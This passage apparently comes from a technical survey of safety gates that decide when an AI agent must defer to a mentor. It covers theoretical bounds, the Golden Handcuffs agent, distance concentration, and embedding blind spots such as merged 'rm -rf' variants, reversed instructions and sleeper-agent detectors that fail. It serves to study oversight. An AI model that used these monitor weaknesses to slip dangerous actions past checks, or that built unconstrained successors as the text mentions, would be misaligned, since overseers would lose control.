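Plaut and colleagues also extend the result from avoiding disaster to doing useful work. An agent that adds little risk under every payoff function satisfying the assumption must end up in much the same states as the mentor would, so it collects nearly the same reward. The total shortfall is at most about $T$ times the bound on added risk, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero, even in an environment where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

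### The price of dimension

The exponent $n$ in the packing term is expensive. At a spacing of 0.1, a unit square holds on the order of 100 points, and a ten-dimensional unit cube on the order of 10 billion. To keep both the risk and the questions under control, Plaut and colleagues set

$$\varepsilon = T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}, \qquad \text{number of questions} \approx T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} .$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the share of steps on which the agent asks, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table shows this share for a million steps, leaving out the constants and the diameter term. The value 768 is a common length for text embeddings.

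| Dimension $n$ | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Share of steps with a question | Steps needed to bring that share to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | $10^{6}$ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 768 | 0.98 | 99% | $10^{1538}$ |

An agent with these settings would ask at least this often, because the random checks alone account for that share. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large.

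The bound on added risk contains the same factor, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With two dimensions and a million steps, the number of mistakes is on the order of 10 times the logarithmic factor, and each adds at most $0.01L$, so the bound is about $0.1L$ times the logarithmic factor. With 768 dimensions the 0.1 becomes 0.99, so after the agent has asked almost constantly for a million steps, the guarantee has improved by about 1%. The distance threshold is also very loose, at about 0.98. For embeddings scaled to length one, that corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.52, so the gate would treat two quite loosely related texts as neighbours.

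These results don't show that a practical gate on 768-number embeddings must ask 99% of the time. Plaut and colleagues chose the number of random checks to make a worst-case proof work. The settings in the 2024 paper would give 25% at $n = 2$ and 72% at $n = 10$, with a slightly stronger bound on risk, so the percentages depend partly on how they balance questions against risk. Real situations may also occupy a small part of the space, and far fewer examples would then cover them. The agent in the theorem also starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

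The omitted constants, however, loosen the bound. With the packing constant put back, and states spread over a region of diameter 1, the bound at $n = 10$ allows more than 300 million questions per action in a run of a million steps, so it is true but rules nothing out. The learning program also takes a lot of computation, since its list of candidate policies can reach $(41T)^d$ entries, where $d$ measures the flexibility of the policy class. For $d = 2$ and a million steps, the list can have about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ entries.

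So the theorem gives no support to a gate on long embeddings that triggers a query on, say, 2% of steps. Such a gate might work well, but only testing could show whether it does.

### What goes wrong without the assumption

The 2024 paper also proves that an agent can't do without local generalization. In the proof's example, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The mentor takes action 1 inside one short interval and action 0 everywhere else, and a single departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The mentor's policy is about as simple as a policy can be, and the agent even knows its form.

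Suppose an agent takes a million steps and asks 100 questions. The line is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the special interval is placed in one of them at random. A question in any other section reveals only that the interval isn't there, so the agent has at most a 1% chance of finding it. But about 100 of the million states will fall inside it. If the agent always takes action 0 without asking, one of those states is fatal. If it tries action 1 in a section it hasn't checked, it is almost certainly wrong. The mentor is certain to survive, but the agent has only about a 1% chance. Plaut and colleagues prove that as $T$ grows, the worst-case chance of disaster approaches 1 for every algorithm whose share of questions approaches zero.

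The construction violates local generalization at the edges of the interval, where two states can be arbitrarily close and still require opposite actions. Many rules about permissions and deletions have edges like this. For example, a file one day inside a legal retention period looks almost the same as a file one day past it, but only the second may be deleted.

A smooth payoff isn't enough either. If the right action in each of the 10,000 sections is instead decided by an independent coin flip, and a wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, local generalization now holds with $L = 1$. But an agent that rarely asks for help still has to guess in most sections, and over a million steps these small risks reduce its chance of survival to about four in a million. The positive result therefore requires both a learnable mentor and a well-behaved distance.

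### The 3 mm spot

Plaut and colleagues discuss the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding that recorded size as a plain number would violate local generalization. They answer that a better encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar. The agent needs only a *nearest-neighbour oracle*, a procedure that returns the distance to the closest relevant stored case, which they argue is easier to build than the full encoding.

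The trouble is that this moves the difficulty into the oracle. Rearranging the inequality shows what it has to deliver:

$$\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge \frac{\text{safety lost by reusing the answer from } s'}{L} .$$

If treating a 3.1 mm spot like a 3 mm spot lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by 0.5, and $L = 1$, the oracle must place the two spots at least 0.5 apart. It can do this only if its distances already reflect the jump at 3 mm, so someone has to build knowledge of the danger into the distances before they can signal it.

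The oracle doesn't need to locate the dangers exactly, as long as it never places two situations close together when they need different treatment. It can overestimate distances, because that only makes the agent ask an unnecessary question. But if it places every situation far from all the others, the agent will ask all the time. A useful oracle must therefore identify which differences don't matter, and for an agent handling files and email, that is a large part of the original problem.

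The choice is harder because the $n$ in the bounds is the dimension of the encoding behind the oracle. An encoding with few numbers requires fewer questions but is more likely to merge a safe case with a dangerous one. Adding numbers can separate the two cases but increases the number of questions, as the table shows.

The 2024 paper suggests that an out-of-distribution (OOD) score could replace the nearest-neighbour distance, but the proof then holds only if the score satisfies the same inequality. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm requires the equivalent of a perfect OOD detector, which they call a major open problem. Experiments would have to show whether distances between text embeddings come close to such a detector.

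### Golden Handcuffs: caution without a metric

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that weighs possible explanations of its world and becomes cautious when it can't rule out one that would be terrible if true. This method doesn't measure distance from past experience.

The agent is Bayesian. It starts with a *prior*, a weight for each model of its environment, and shifts weight towards models that predict its observations well. The models cover every environment that a computer program can simulate, and a program of $b$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-b}$, so simpler environments start with more weight. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as $-B$, where $B$ is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, as the agent sees it, a change could raise its rewards only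 slightly but could lower them a great deal.

Suppose the agent has never permanently deleted a file. One model in its list is "the world works as it always has until the first permanent deletion, and after that every reward is $-B$". This model fits the whole history exactly as well as the ordinary one, so no past observation counts against it. It is also only slightly longer, so it keeps a noticeable weight. If $p$ is the agent's probability that rewards will be $-B$ from now on, the value it expects is at most

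$$(1 - p) \cdot 1 + p \cdot (-B) = 1 - (B + 1)\,p .$$

When the expected value falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor chooses the next action. With $B = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger this. The agent includes this possibility when it plans, so it avoids actions that would lower the value that far. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, to show the agent strategies it might otherwise miss.

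Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly the present moment. The first permanent deletion is very novel, even if its tool call differs from a thousand earlier ones in only one setting, because "stop at the first permanent deletion" is a short program. An ordinary moment in a long routine has no such short description. An embedding might place the deletion close to the earlier calls, and a gate based on distance would then let it through.

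Ebtekar and Cohen prove two guarantees. Under the *capability* guarantee, the agent can expect to do at least about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The share of steps on which a mentor acts also approaches zero. The exponent doesn't depend on dimension, but the constants can be large. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, mentors act about 70% of the time around step one million under the published schedule, and about 4% around step $10^{12}$.

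The other guarantee is about *safety*. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise from the history, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

$$B \ge 2^{K(E) + C}$$

for a fixed constant $C$, the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has caused it. The designer doesn't need to list the disasters in advance, because the guarantee covers every sufficiently simple event at once. But each additional bit of description doubles the required $B$. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs a $B$ of more than $10^{30}$, and the capability bound contains a term that grows with the cube of $B$.

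The protection also depends on the mentors. Once a mentor has caused $E$, the guarantee against a first occurrence no longer applies, although a larger $B$ delays when the agent may cause it on its own. The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that if $E$ is a level of performance beyond any mentor's ability, the agent won't reach it. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints that a mentor might be unable to stop.

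The main obstacle is that no computer can evaluate the rule exactly. To find the expected value, the agent would have to combine the predictions of every possible program. Some of these programs run forever without producing another output, and no general procedure can identify which ones. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter showed in 2020 how to restrict a similar agent to events that a program can recognise quickly, but Ebtekar and Cohen describe the resulting algorithm as still very slow.

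An approximation would also bring back a version of the encoding problem, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. In theory this changes only the constant $C$, but $C$ appears in an exponent, and a practical system would need a language in which the important disasters are short to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks already approximate this kind of reasoning closely enough for existing training methods to work. They leave the question of whether any setting of $B$ makes an agent both cautious and useful to experiments.

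## How distances behave in many dimensions

Longer encodings weaken the bounds of Plaut and colleagues and also change the distances themselves. In many kinds of data, adding coordinates makes the distances from one point to all the others nearly equal. This effect, called *distance concentration*, is a common reason to distrust nearest-neighbour methods on text embeddings, which often have 768 coordinates or more. That distrust is only partly justified, because concentration hides some differences but makes others easier to detect.

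### The theorem and its converse

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, compared the distance from a query point to its nearest stored point, $D_{\min}$, with the distance to its farthest, $D_{\max}$. Let $d_m$ be the distance between a random query and a random stored point in $m$ dimensions, and let $p$ be any positive constant. They prove that if

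$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_m^{\,p})}{\left(\mathbb{E}[d_m^{\,p}]\right)^2} = 0,$$

then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} P\left[ D_{\max} \le (1 + \varepsilon)\, D_{\min} \right] = 1 .$$

The fraction in the condition is the *relative variance*. The proof divides every $d_m^{\,p}$ by its mean, so the rescaled values have a mean of 1. Under the condition, their variance shrinks to zero, so each value approaches 1. Since the number of stored points is fixed, the smallest and largest values also approach 1, and so does their ratio.

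The condition holds for independent coordinates with the same distribution and finite moments. It also holds for some data sets in which every coordinate is correlated with every other. It fails when each point's coordinates are all equal, because the points then lie on a line regardless of the number of dimensions.

A limit doesn't show how soon the effect appears, so Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, that ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in 20 dimensions the farthest point was only four times as far away. They conclude that nearest neighbours can become meaningless with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

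Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, prove the converse. If $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ approaches 1, the relative variance approaches zero, as long as the sample is large enough for the mean of $d_m^{\,p}$ to lie between the smallest and largest observed values. Data whose relative variance stays above zero therefore keep some contrast in any number of dimensions.

They give a family of such data, in which hidden factors influence many coordinates at once and each coordinate also has its own noise. Take one factor and let it and the noise be standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1). If the factor influences a fraction $f$ of the coordinates, the relative variance of squared distance approaches

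$$\frac{2}{(1 + 1/f)^2} .$$

The relative variance is 0.5 when the shared factor affects every coordinate and 0.017 when it affects a tenth of them. For 768 unrelated normal coordinates, it is 2/768, or 0.0026. Contrast between distances therefore depends on how much structure the coordinates share, and the number of coordinates is a poor guide to it. Durrant and Kabán found the same in real data. Distances between documents, represented by thousands of word counts, were well spread out, while distances between gene-expression samples with a similar number of coordinates were much more concentrated.

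### A worked example with normal coordinates

Suppose each point has $m$ coordinates, all independent standard normal numbers. The difference between two points then has a variance of 2 in each coordinate, so the typical distance is about $\sqrt{2m}$. The standard deviation of the distance stays close to 1 however large $m$ is.

We shift the new situation away from the familiar data in one of two ways. A *narrow* shift adds 5 to one coordinate, and a *broad* shift adds 0.5 to every coordinate. In the table, the AUROC is the chance that a shifted point lies farther from a random stored point than an unshifted point does.

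| | 2 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance | 1.8 | 6.2 | 39.2 |
| Spread | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Narrow shift: rise in typical distance | 3.7 spreads | 1.7 spreads | 0.3 spreads |
| Narrow shift: AUROC | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Broad shift: rise in typical distance | 0.1 spreads | 0.4 spreads | 2.4 spreads |
| Broad shift: AUROC | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

In high dimensions, a shift of length $s$ raises the typical distance by roughly

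$$\frac{s^2}{2\sqrt{2m}} .$$

For the narrow shift, $s^2$ is always 25, so the rise shrinks as $m$ grows, and concentration makes the shift harder to detect. For the broad shift, $s^2$ is $0.25m$, so the rise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, and concentration makes the shift easier to detect.

The theorem is about the distances from one query to many stored points, whereas a novelty gate checks each query's distance against a fixed threshold. In 768 dimensions, the stored points all lie roughly 41.6 from a broadly shifted query, so it is hard to tell which of them is most relevant. The gate only has to detect that 41.6 is larger than the usual 39.2, which is much easier.

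A gate that uses the nearest of many stored cases does better on broad shifts but still misses most narrow ones. With 10,000 stored points in 768 dimensions, the nearest one is about 35.9 from a familiar query, with a spread of about 0.55. A threshold of 36.8 passes 95% of familiar queries and, by the same approximation, stops about 99% of broadly shifted queries but only about 14% of narrowly shifted ones. The narrow shift is five standard deviations in one coordinate, so a rule that checked only that coordinate would catch almost every case.

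### Reasons not to over-read the theorem

Neighbours can stay correct even while contrast disappears. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, treat each observed point as a true position plus independent noise in every coordinate. They then ask whether the noisy distances put neighbours in the right order. Suppose $y$ is truly closer to $x$ than $z$ is, and define the gap

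$$\lVert x - z \rVert^2 - \lVert x - y \rVert^2 .$$

When the true differences in individual coordinates are bounded, the chance of getting the order right approaches 1 if the gap grows faster than $\sqrt{m}$. If the gap grows more slowly, the chance approaches one half, however small the noise. Noise adds an amount proportional to $m$ to every squared distance, so a gap that grows like $m^{0.6}$ becomes a negligible share of the total, and contrast vanishes. The order is still almost always right, because $m^{0.6}$ grows faster than $\sqrt{m}$.

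Their formula also fits the worked example, in which $x$ and $y$ have the same true position and each of the 768 coordinates has standard normal noise. If $z$ differs from $x$ by 0.5 in every coordinate, the noisy distances correctly rank $y$ as closer to $x$ than $z$ is about 97% of the time, but this drops to about 60% if $z$ differs by 5 in only one coordinate.

In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) complain that people confuse distance concentration with a separate problem, in which irrelevant attributes conceal the relevant ones. The table shows why the distinction matters. Outlier detection improves with dimension when the shift is broad, because each new coordinate adds a little evidence of it, but when the shift is narrow, each new coordinate adds only noise.

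Beyer and colleagues also describe exceptions to their warning. Neighbours stay meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them. If it falls outside every cluster, the choice of nearest cluster can become meaningless. That matters less for a gate, which only needs to detect that all the clusters are far away.

Another exception is data with a low *intrinsic dimension*, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe how the data vary, at least locally. The surface of a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when the sheet is crumpled in three dimensions. When Beyer and colleagues simulated points on a plane and recorded them with up to 100 coordinates, distances behaved as they do in one or two dimensions.

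### Relative contrast and hubs

He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, measure concentration in a finite data set with the **relative contrast**, the mean distance divided by the nearest distance:

$$C_r = \frac{D_{\text{mean}}}{D_{\min}} .$$

A value near 1 means that the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than a random point. In the 768-dimensional example, the value is 39.2/35.9, or about 1.09. Real data can have a much higher value, even with more dimensions. Using straight-line distance, He and colleagues measured 4.81 on colour histograms of images with 1,382 coordinates, but only 1.78 on another kind of image description with 384 coordinates.

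Relative contrast also rises with the number of stored points, but slowly in high dimensions. In the normal-distribution example, going from 10,000 stored points to a million reduces the distance to the nearest one from about 35.9 to about 35.0. Collecting more cases is therefore an inefficient way to restore contrast when the data fill the space.

Concentration often comes with **hubness**, in which a few points are the nearest neighbours of many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count how often each point appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always $k$, but in high dimensions a few *hubs* have very large counts and many *antihubs* have a count of zero. The usual measure of hubness is the skewness of the counts, which is zero when they are symmetric around their average. For 10,000 normally distributed points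 and $k = 5$, the skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain hubs with Pythagoras' theorem. Two independent high-dimensional normal vectors are nearly perpendicular, so

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 \approx \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert y \rVert^2 .$$

In many dimensions, a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is slightly closer to all the other points, so it becomes a hub, the nearest neighbour of many points. If the points are spread evenly over a sphere, none is more central than the others and the hubs disappear.

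Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness doesn't occur when "neighbour" means any point within a fixed radius, as it does in a simple threshold gate. Hubness can still harm a system like PI-SRL, which copies the action of the nearest case, because one hub could supply the action for many unrelated situations.

The geometry behind hubs can also directly cause errors in a simple gate. In the 768-dimensional example, familiar points all lie about 27.7 from the centre, so a query exactly at the centre is highly unusual. Yet its nearest stored point is only about 25 away, compared with 35.9 for a familiar query, and the gate would rate it as more familiar than any real situation. Salvy and colleagues built a similar case from two sets of points that don't overlap. In high dimensions, points in the second set appeared closer to the first set than the points of the first set were to each other.

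### Measurements on current embeddings

Distances between real texts are partly concentrated. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, ran 50,000 twenty-word passages from each of three text collections through five language models and represented each passage by the model's last internal vector. For every model, the smallest distances were well separated from zero. With one model, Pythia, no two passages from a collection of books were closer than 15, and only two distances were below 20. The distances were still less tightly bunched than those between random normal vectors. Some passages were hubs, and these appeared as neighbours of texts with quite different meanings. These vectors come from models trained to predict text, so they may behave differently from embeddings trained for comparing texts.

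Hubs can also be severe in retrieval systems, which use embeddings trained for comparison. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a standard search data set, in which each query retrieved its ten nearest passages. With one way of reducing a passage to a single vector, 97.45% of the passages were never retrieved. Some of that is unavoidable, since the queries return only 69,800 results in total, which leaves out at least 30% of the passages. The rest depends heavily on the method. Another way of forming the vectors cut the skewness to a quarter of that for ordinary averaging.

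Salvy and colleagues reported hubness figures for images and audio. Across 17 combinations of data set and encoder, 9% to 31% of items were never among the five nearest neighbours of any other item.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are much lower than the number of coordinates. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) starts from a real medical text, has a language model write 3,000 variations of it, and embeds them in 768 coordinates. The estimated intrinsic dimension was around 20 with GPT-2. It ranged from 10 to 21 with a Mistral model and from 4 to 32 with a Llama model, depending on how much randomness the model used. These estimates are for variations of one text, and a reference set that covers many tasks could vary in more ways.

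The estimates also depend on the method. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each of $N$ points to its first and second neighbours:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log (r_{2,i} / r_{1,i})} .$$

In high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio of the second distance to the first is close to 1 and the estimated dimension is high. If the logarithm of this ratio averages 0.05, the estimate is 20. A cluster of hubs can create ratios near 1 artificially, because both nearest neighbours are then hubs at nearly the same distance.

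Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found that a hub of short vectors inflates dimension estimates for the tables language models use to turn tokens into vectors. With an estimator based on five neighbours, the estimated dimension for the Pythia models rose from 27 to 122 as the models grew. After Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, it stayed between about 10 and 17 at every size. The same test on eleven tables from various models gave estimates of about 10 to 20 for ten tables and 74 for the other. These vectors represent single tokens, so the warning about hubs still applies to whole passages but the numbers don't. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports that estimates change with the encoder and that different estimators aren't directly comparable. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality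 of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) compared embeddings made with different prompts and found that the instruction given to an encoder affects their redundancy.

A few directions may also dominate the distances. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 measures of similarity on 19 text encoders. Cosine similarity worked best for encoders that spread their variance evenly, but measures based on ranks or absolute differences did clearly better when a few directions held most of the variance. Removing those directions nearly eliminated the advantage of the rank and absolute-difference measures.

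The recent figures for the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the distances divided by their mean, come from synthetic vectors. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) drew 500 vectors at a time from several distributions, in up to 10,000 dimensions. Once the coordinates were standardized, the coefficient fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for every distribution, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. For normal coordinates it is about $0.71/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.026 at 768 dimensions. Lopez Fune also reports a falling relative contrast, but defines it as $(D_{\max} - D_{\min})/D_{\min}$, so the values can't be compared with those of He and colleagues.

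Synthetic results like these are a baseline for vectors with unrelated coordinates, and results on real text can differ greatly from it. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), for example, mean distance between pairs tracked the diversity of simulated data well, but on natural text its average correlation with diversity dropped to about half.

### Setting the threshold

If text embeddings behave more like 20 independent dimensions than 768, the middle column of the table is the better guide. Narrow differences are then easier to detect than 768 dimensions would suggest, and broad ones are harder. Even with 20 dimensions, the formula for Plaut and colleagues' bound would have the agent ask for help on about 72% of a million steps.

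A designer can check which case applies by measuring distances between random pairs of the agent's situations. If the coefficient of variation of these distances is $c$, it corresponds to about $1/(2c^2)$ independent normal coordinates, so 0.1 means about 50 and 0.026 about 740. Beyer and colleagues recommend a similar check before relying on neighbours, comparing the nearest distance with the distance to a random point.

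When distances do concentrate, the threshold has little margin for error. In the 768-dimensional example, the threshold of 36.8 is only 2.5% above the average for familiar queries. If a new prompt template or encoder version made every distance 2.5% longer, the gate would stop half the familiar cases. Whenever the encoding changes, the threshold therefore needs recalibrating on familiar cases that are not in the reference set.

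The threshold also needs recalibrating as the reference set grows. If the number of stored points rises from 10,000 to a million and the threshold stays at 36.8, the gate almost never stops a familiar query, but it catches only about 80% of the broad shifts instead of 99%. It stops fewer queries even though neither the agent nor its environment has become safer.

Correcting for hubs can help, but it can also complicate the use of a gate. In tests by Salvy and colleagues, scaling every vector to unit length reduced the average share of antihubs from 20% to 12%. An older method, ICDM, brought the share close to zero by repeatedly rescaling distances to allow for how crowded each point's surroundings are. But for a new query, ICDM only ranks the stored points. A threshold requires an actual distance, so Salvy and colleagues extended the method to supply one.

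Recalibration and hub correction don't recover a difference in a few coordinates when variation in hundreds of others hides it. To catch it, the designer needs a separate check on the feature that differs or an encoding that gives that feature more weight. With a learned embedding, the network's training determines whether a dangerous change affects a few coordinates or many.

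## Distances between texts measured with learned embeddings

Concentration and hubs can affect any long encoding, but how much a given difference between texts changes the distance depends on the encoder's training.

### How training sets the distances

A sentence encoder, the network that produces a text's embedding, learns from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. In each pair, one text is the anchor $q$ and the other is the match $p^+$. Random texts from other pairs usually serve as the negatives $p^-$. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common training loss, which for one anchor is

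$$\ell(q) = -\log \frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{\operatorname{sim}(q,\,p^+)} + \sum_{p^-} e^{\operatorname{sim}(q,\,p^-)}} ,$$

where sim is cosine similarity. Reducing this loss moves matching texts together and other texts apart. Truong and colleagues started from MPNet, an encoder that had already gone through a billion sentence pairs.

Random negatives are easy to tell from the match. Software usually multiplies each similarity by a constant, often 20, before taking the exponential. If the match has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and a single negative on an unrelated subject has 0.1, the loss is below one millionth, so training on this example barely changes the network. If the negative is instead the anchor with "not" inserted, at a similarity of 0.78, the loss is 0.51. Random sampling almost never produces such a negative, so a network can reach a very low loss by encoding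 little more than topic and wording.

Learned embeddings can place a sentence closer to one that contradicts it than to one that agrees with it. MPNet gives "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

### One stray space

The command `rm -rf ~/build` deletes the `build` folder in the user's home directory. With one extra space it becomes `rm -rf ~/ build`, which deletes everything in the home directory. A third version, `rm --recursive --force "$HOME/build"`, does the same as the first but shares much less text with it. A gate that has stored the first command as safe should allow the third and stop the second, but a gate that compares wording is likely to do the opposite.

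Some encoders give the first two commands the same embedding, so no threshold can separate them. The small and popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, splits its input at spaces and punctuation marks and then drops the spaces, which turns both commands into the same sequence of tokens. The two workspaces discussed earlier had identical transcripts because the backup was hidden, whereas here the evidence of danger is in the transcript and the encoder discards it. Tokenizers that keep spaces preserve the difference, but training on ordinary sentence pairs does little to make a network weight it heavily.

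### Negation, numbers and small edits

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard in a working agent system. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. The lowest score was 0.832, and a rewrite that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because faithful rewrites scored in much the same range.

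Part of the trouble is that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but may replace nearly all of its words when they restate it. In Frias's main test set, word overlap with the original (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two texts) was about 0.72 for a natural reversal and about 0.06 for a full restatement. When Frias compared these two groups, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal scored as more faithful than every restatement.

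That comparison makes encoders look worse than they are. When reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap, the two strongest of nine encoder configurations separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Their embeddings contain information about meaning, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The audited system's encoder stayed near chance even in these balanced tests. Frias also tried a gate that takes word overlap into account. Fitted on the main test set, it scored 0.750 on one of the two sets of rewrites used to test the guard and 0.533 on the other, which came from a separate writing session. Guessing would score 0.5. The tests were small, with ten pairs per condition and one deployed system, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

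Negation may not be the hardest change in meaning for embeddings to detect, although it gets most of the attention in this literature. Frias's guard did worst on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) used software to make one controlled change to the meaning of an English text, then checked whether an encoder placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Across 14 encoders, an added negation was the easiest change to detect. Swapping who did what to whom, substituting an antonym and using a broader term ("bird" for "penguin") were all harder.

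Accuracy was also about 16% lower for paragraphs than for sentences in one of the data sets, although the change still affected only one sentence. The averages cover hundreds of languages, many of them rare online, so they understate performance in English. But the effect of length is a problem for an agent whose context runs to many pages.

Numbers are also a problem for embeddings. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. On average, thirteen models placed the question closer to the correct answer 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was 50%. The best result was 74%, for one model on numbers like 0.8. This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, but applying a rule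 such as "refunds over $500 need approval" requires the same kind of comparison.

Training can reduce the tendency of embeddings to place a sentence close to its negation. Truong and colleagues had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained an embedding model to place the negated versions far from the originals. The similarity between "real" and "a hoax" in the example fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54, but the average on general benchmarks fell from 58.8 to 57.1 and the score for retrieving documents fell from 43 to 36. Doing the same for tool calls would require examples of the edits that make a call dangerous.

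### Similarity to safe responses

If the reference set contains only safe text, similarity to it might still indicate safety. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested the simplest version of this idea, which averages the embeddings of responses labelled safe and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average. Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed such a score in 2025 to detect sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. Kadadekar compared it with a score that also uses unsafe examples, subtracting the average unsafe embedding from the average safe one and measuring how far a response lies in the resulting direction.

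The comparison needs care because the prompt alone can help predict whether a response is labelled unsafe. A question about making a weapon, for example, gets more unsafe answers than one about cooking. In the full versions of two human-labelled collections, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, a score based only on the prompt reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.83. Kadadekar therefore kept only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. The prompt-only score's AUROC then dropped to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

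A third collection, Aegis 2.0, has labels from a jury of language models. Its prompts were not matched, and the prompt-only score still reached 0.62 to 0.65, so some of its results may reflect the prompts rather than the answers.

Kadadekar encoded the responses with two sentence encoders (MiniLM and MPNet) and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, averaging Qwen2.5's internal vectors over each response. The ranges below cover all four encoders. Here the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one.

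| Score | BeaverTails (human labels) | PKU-SafeRLHF (human labels) | Aegis 2.0 (model jury) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe-minus-unsafe direction | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Linear classifier trained on both labels | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

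On the human-labelled data, similarity to the safe average performed close to chance. On Aegis, unsafe responses tended to resemble the safe average more than safe responses did. Counts of words, punctuation and other surface features did better on all three collections. The safe-minus-unsafe direction beat chance in all twelve combinations of collection and encoder, so the embeddings did contain information about safety.

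Even that direction makes a poor filter. When the threshold let through about 5% of unsafe responses, the filter accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe ones on PKU-SafeRLHF and less than 10% on BeaverTails.

### Why safe examples don't show which way is safer

Kadadekar also proves that the ranking can come out either way for the same safe data. Scale every embedding to length one, and let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the average safe and unsafe embeddings. The mean score of safe responses minus the mean score of unsafe ones is

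$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \mu_s \rVert^2 - \mu_u \cdot \mu_s}{\lVert \mu_s \rVert} .$$

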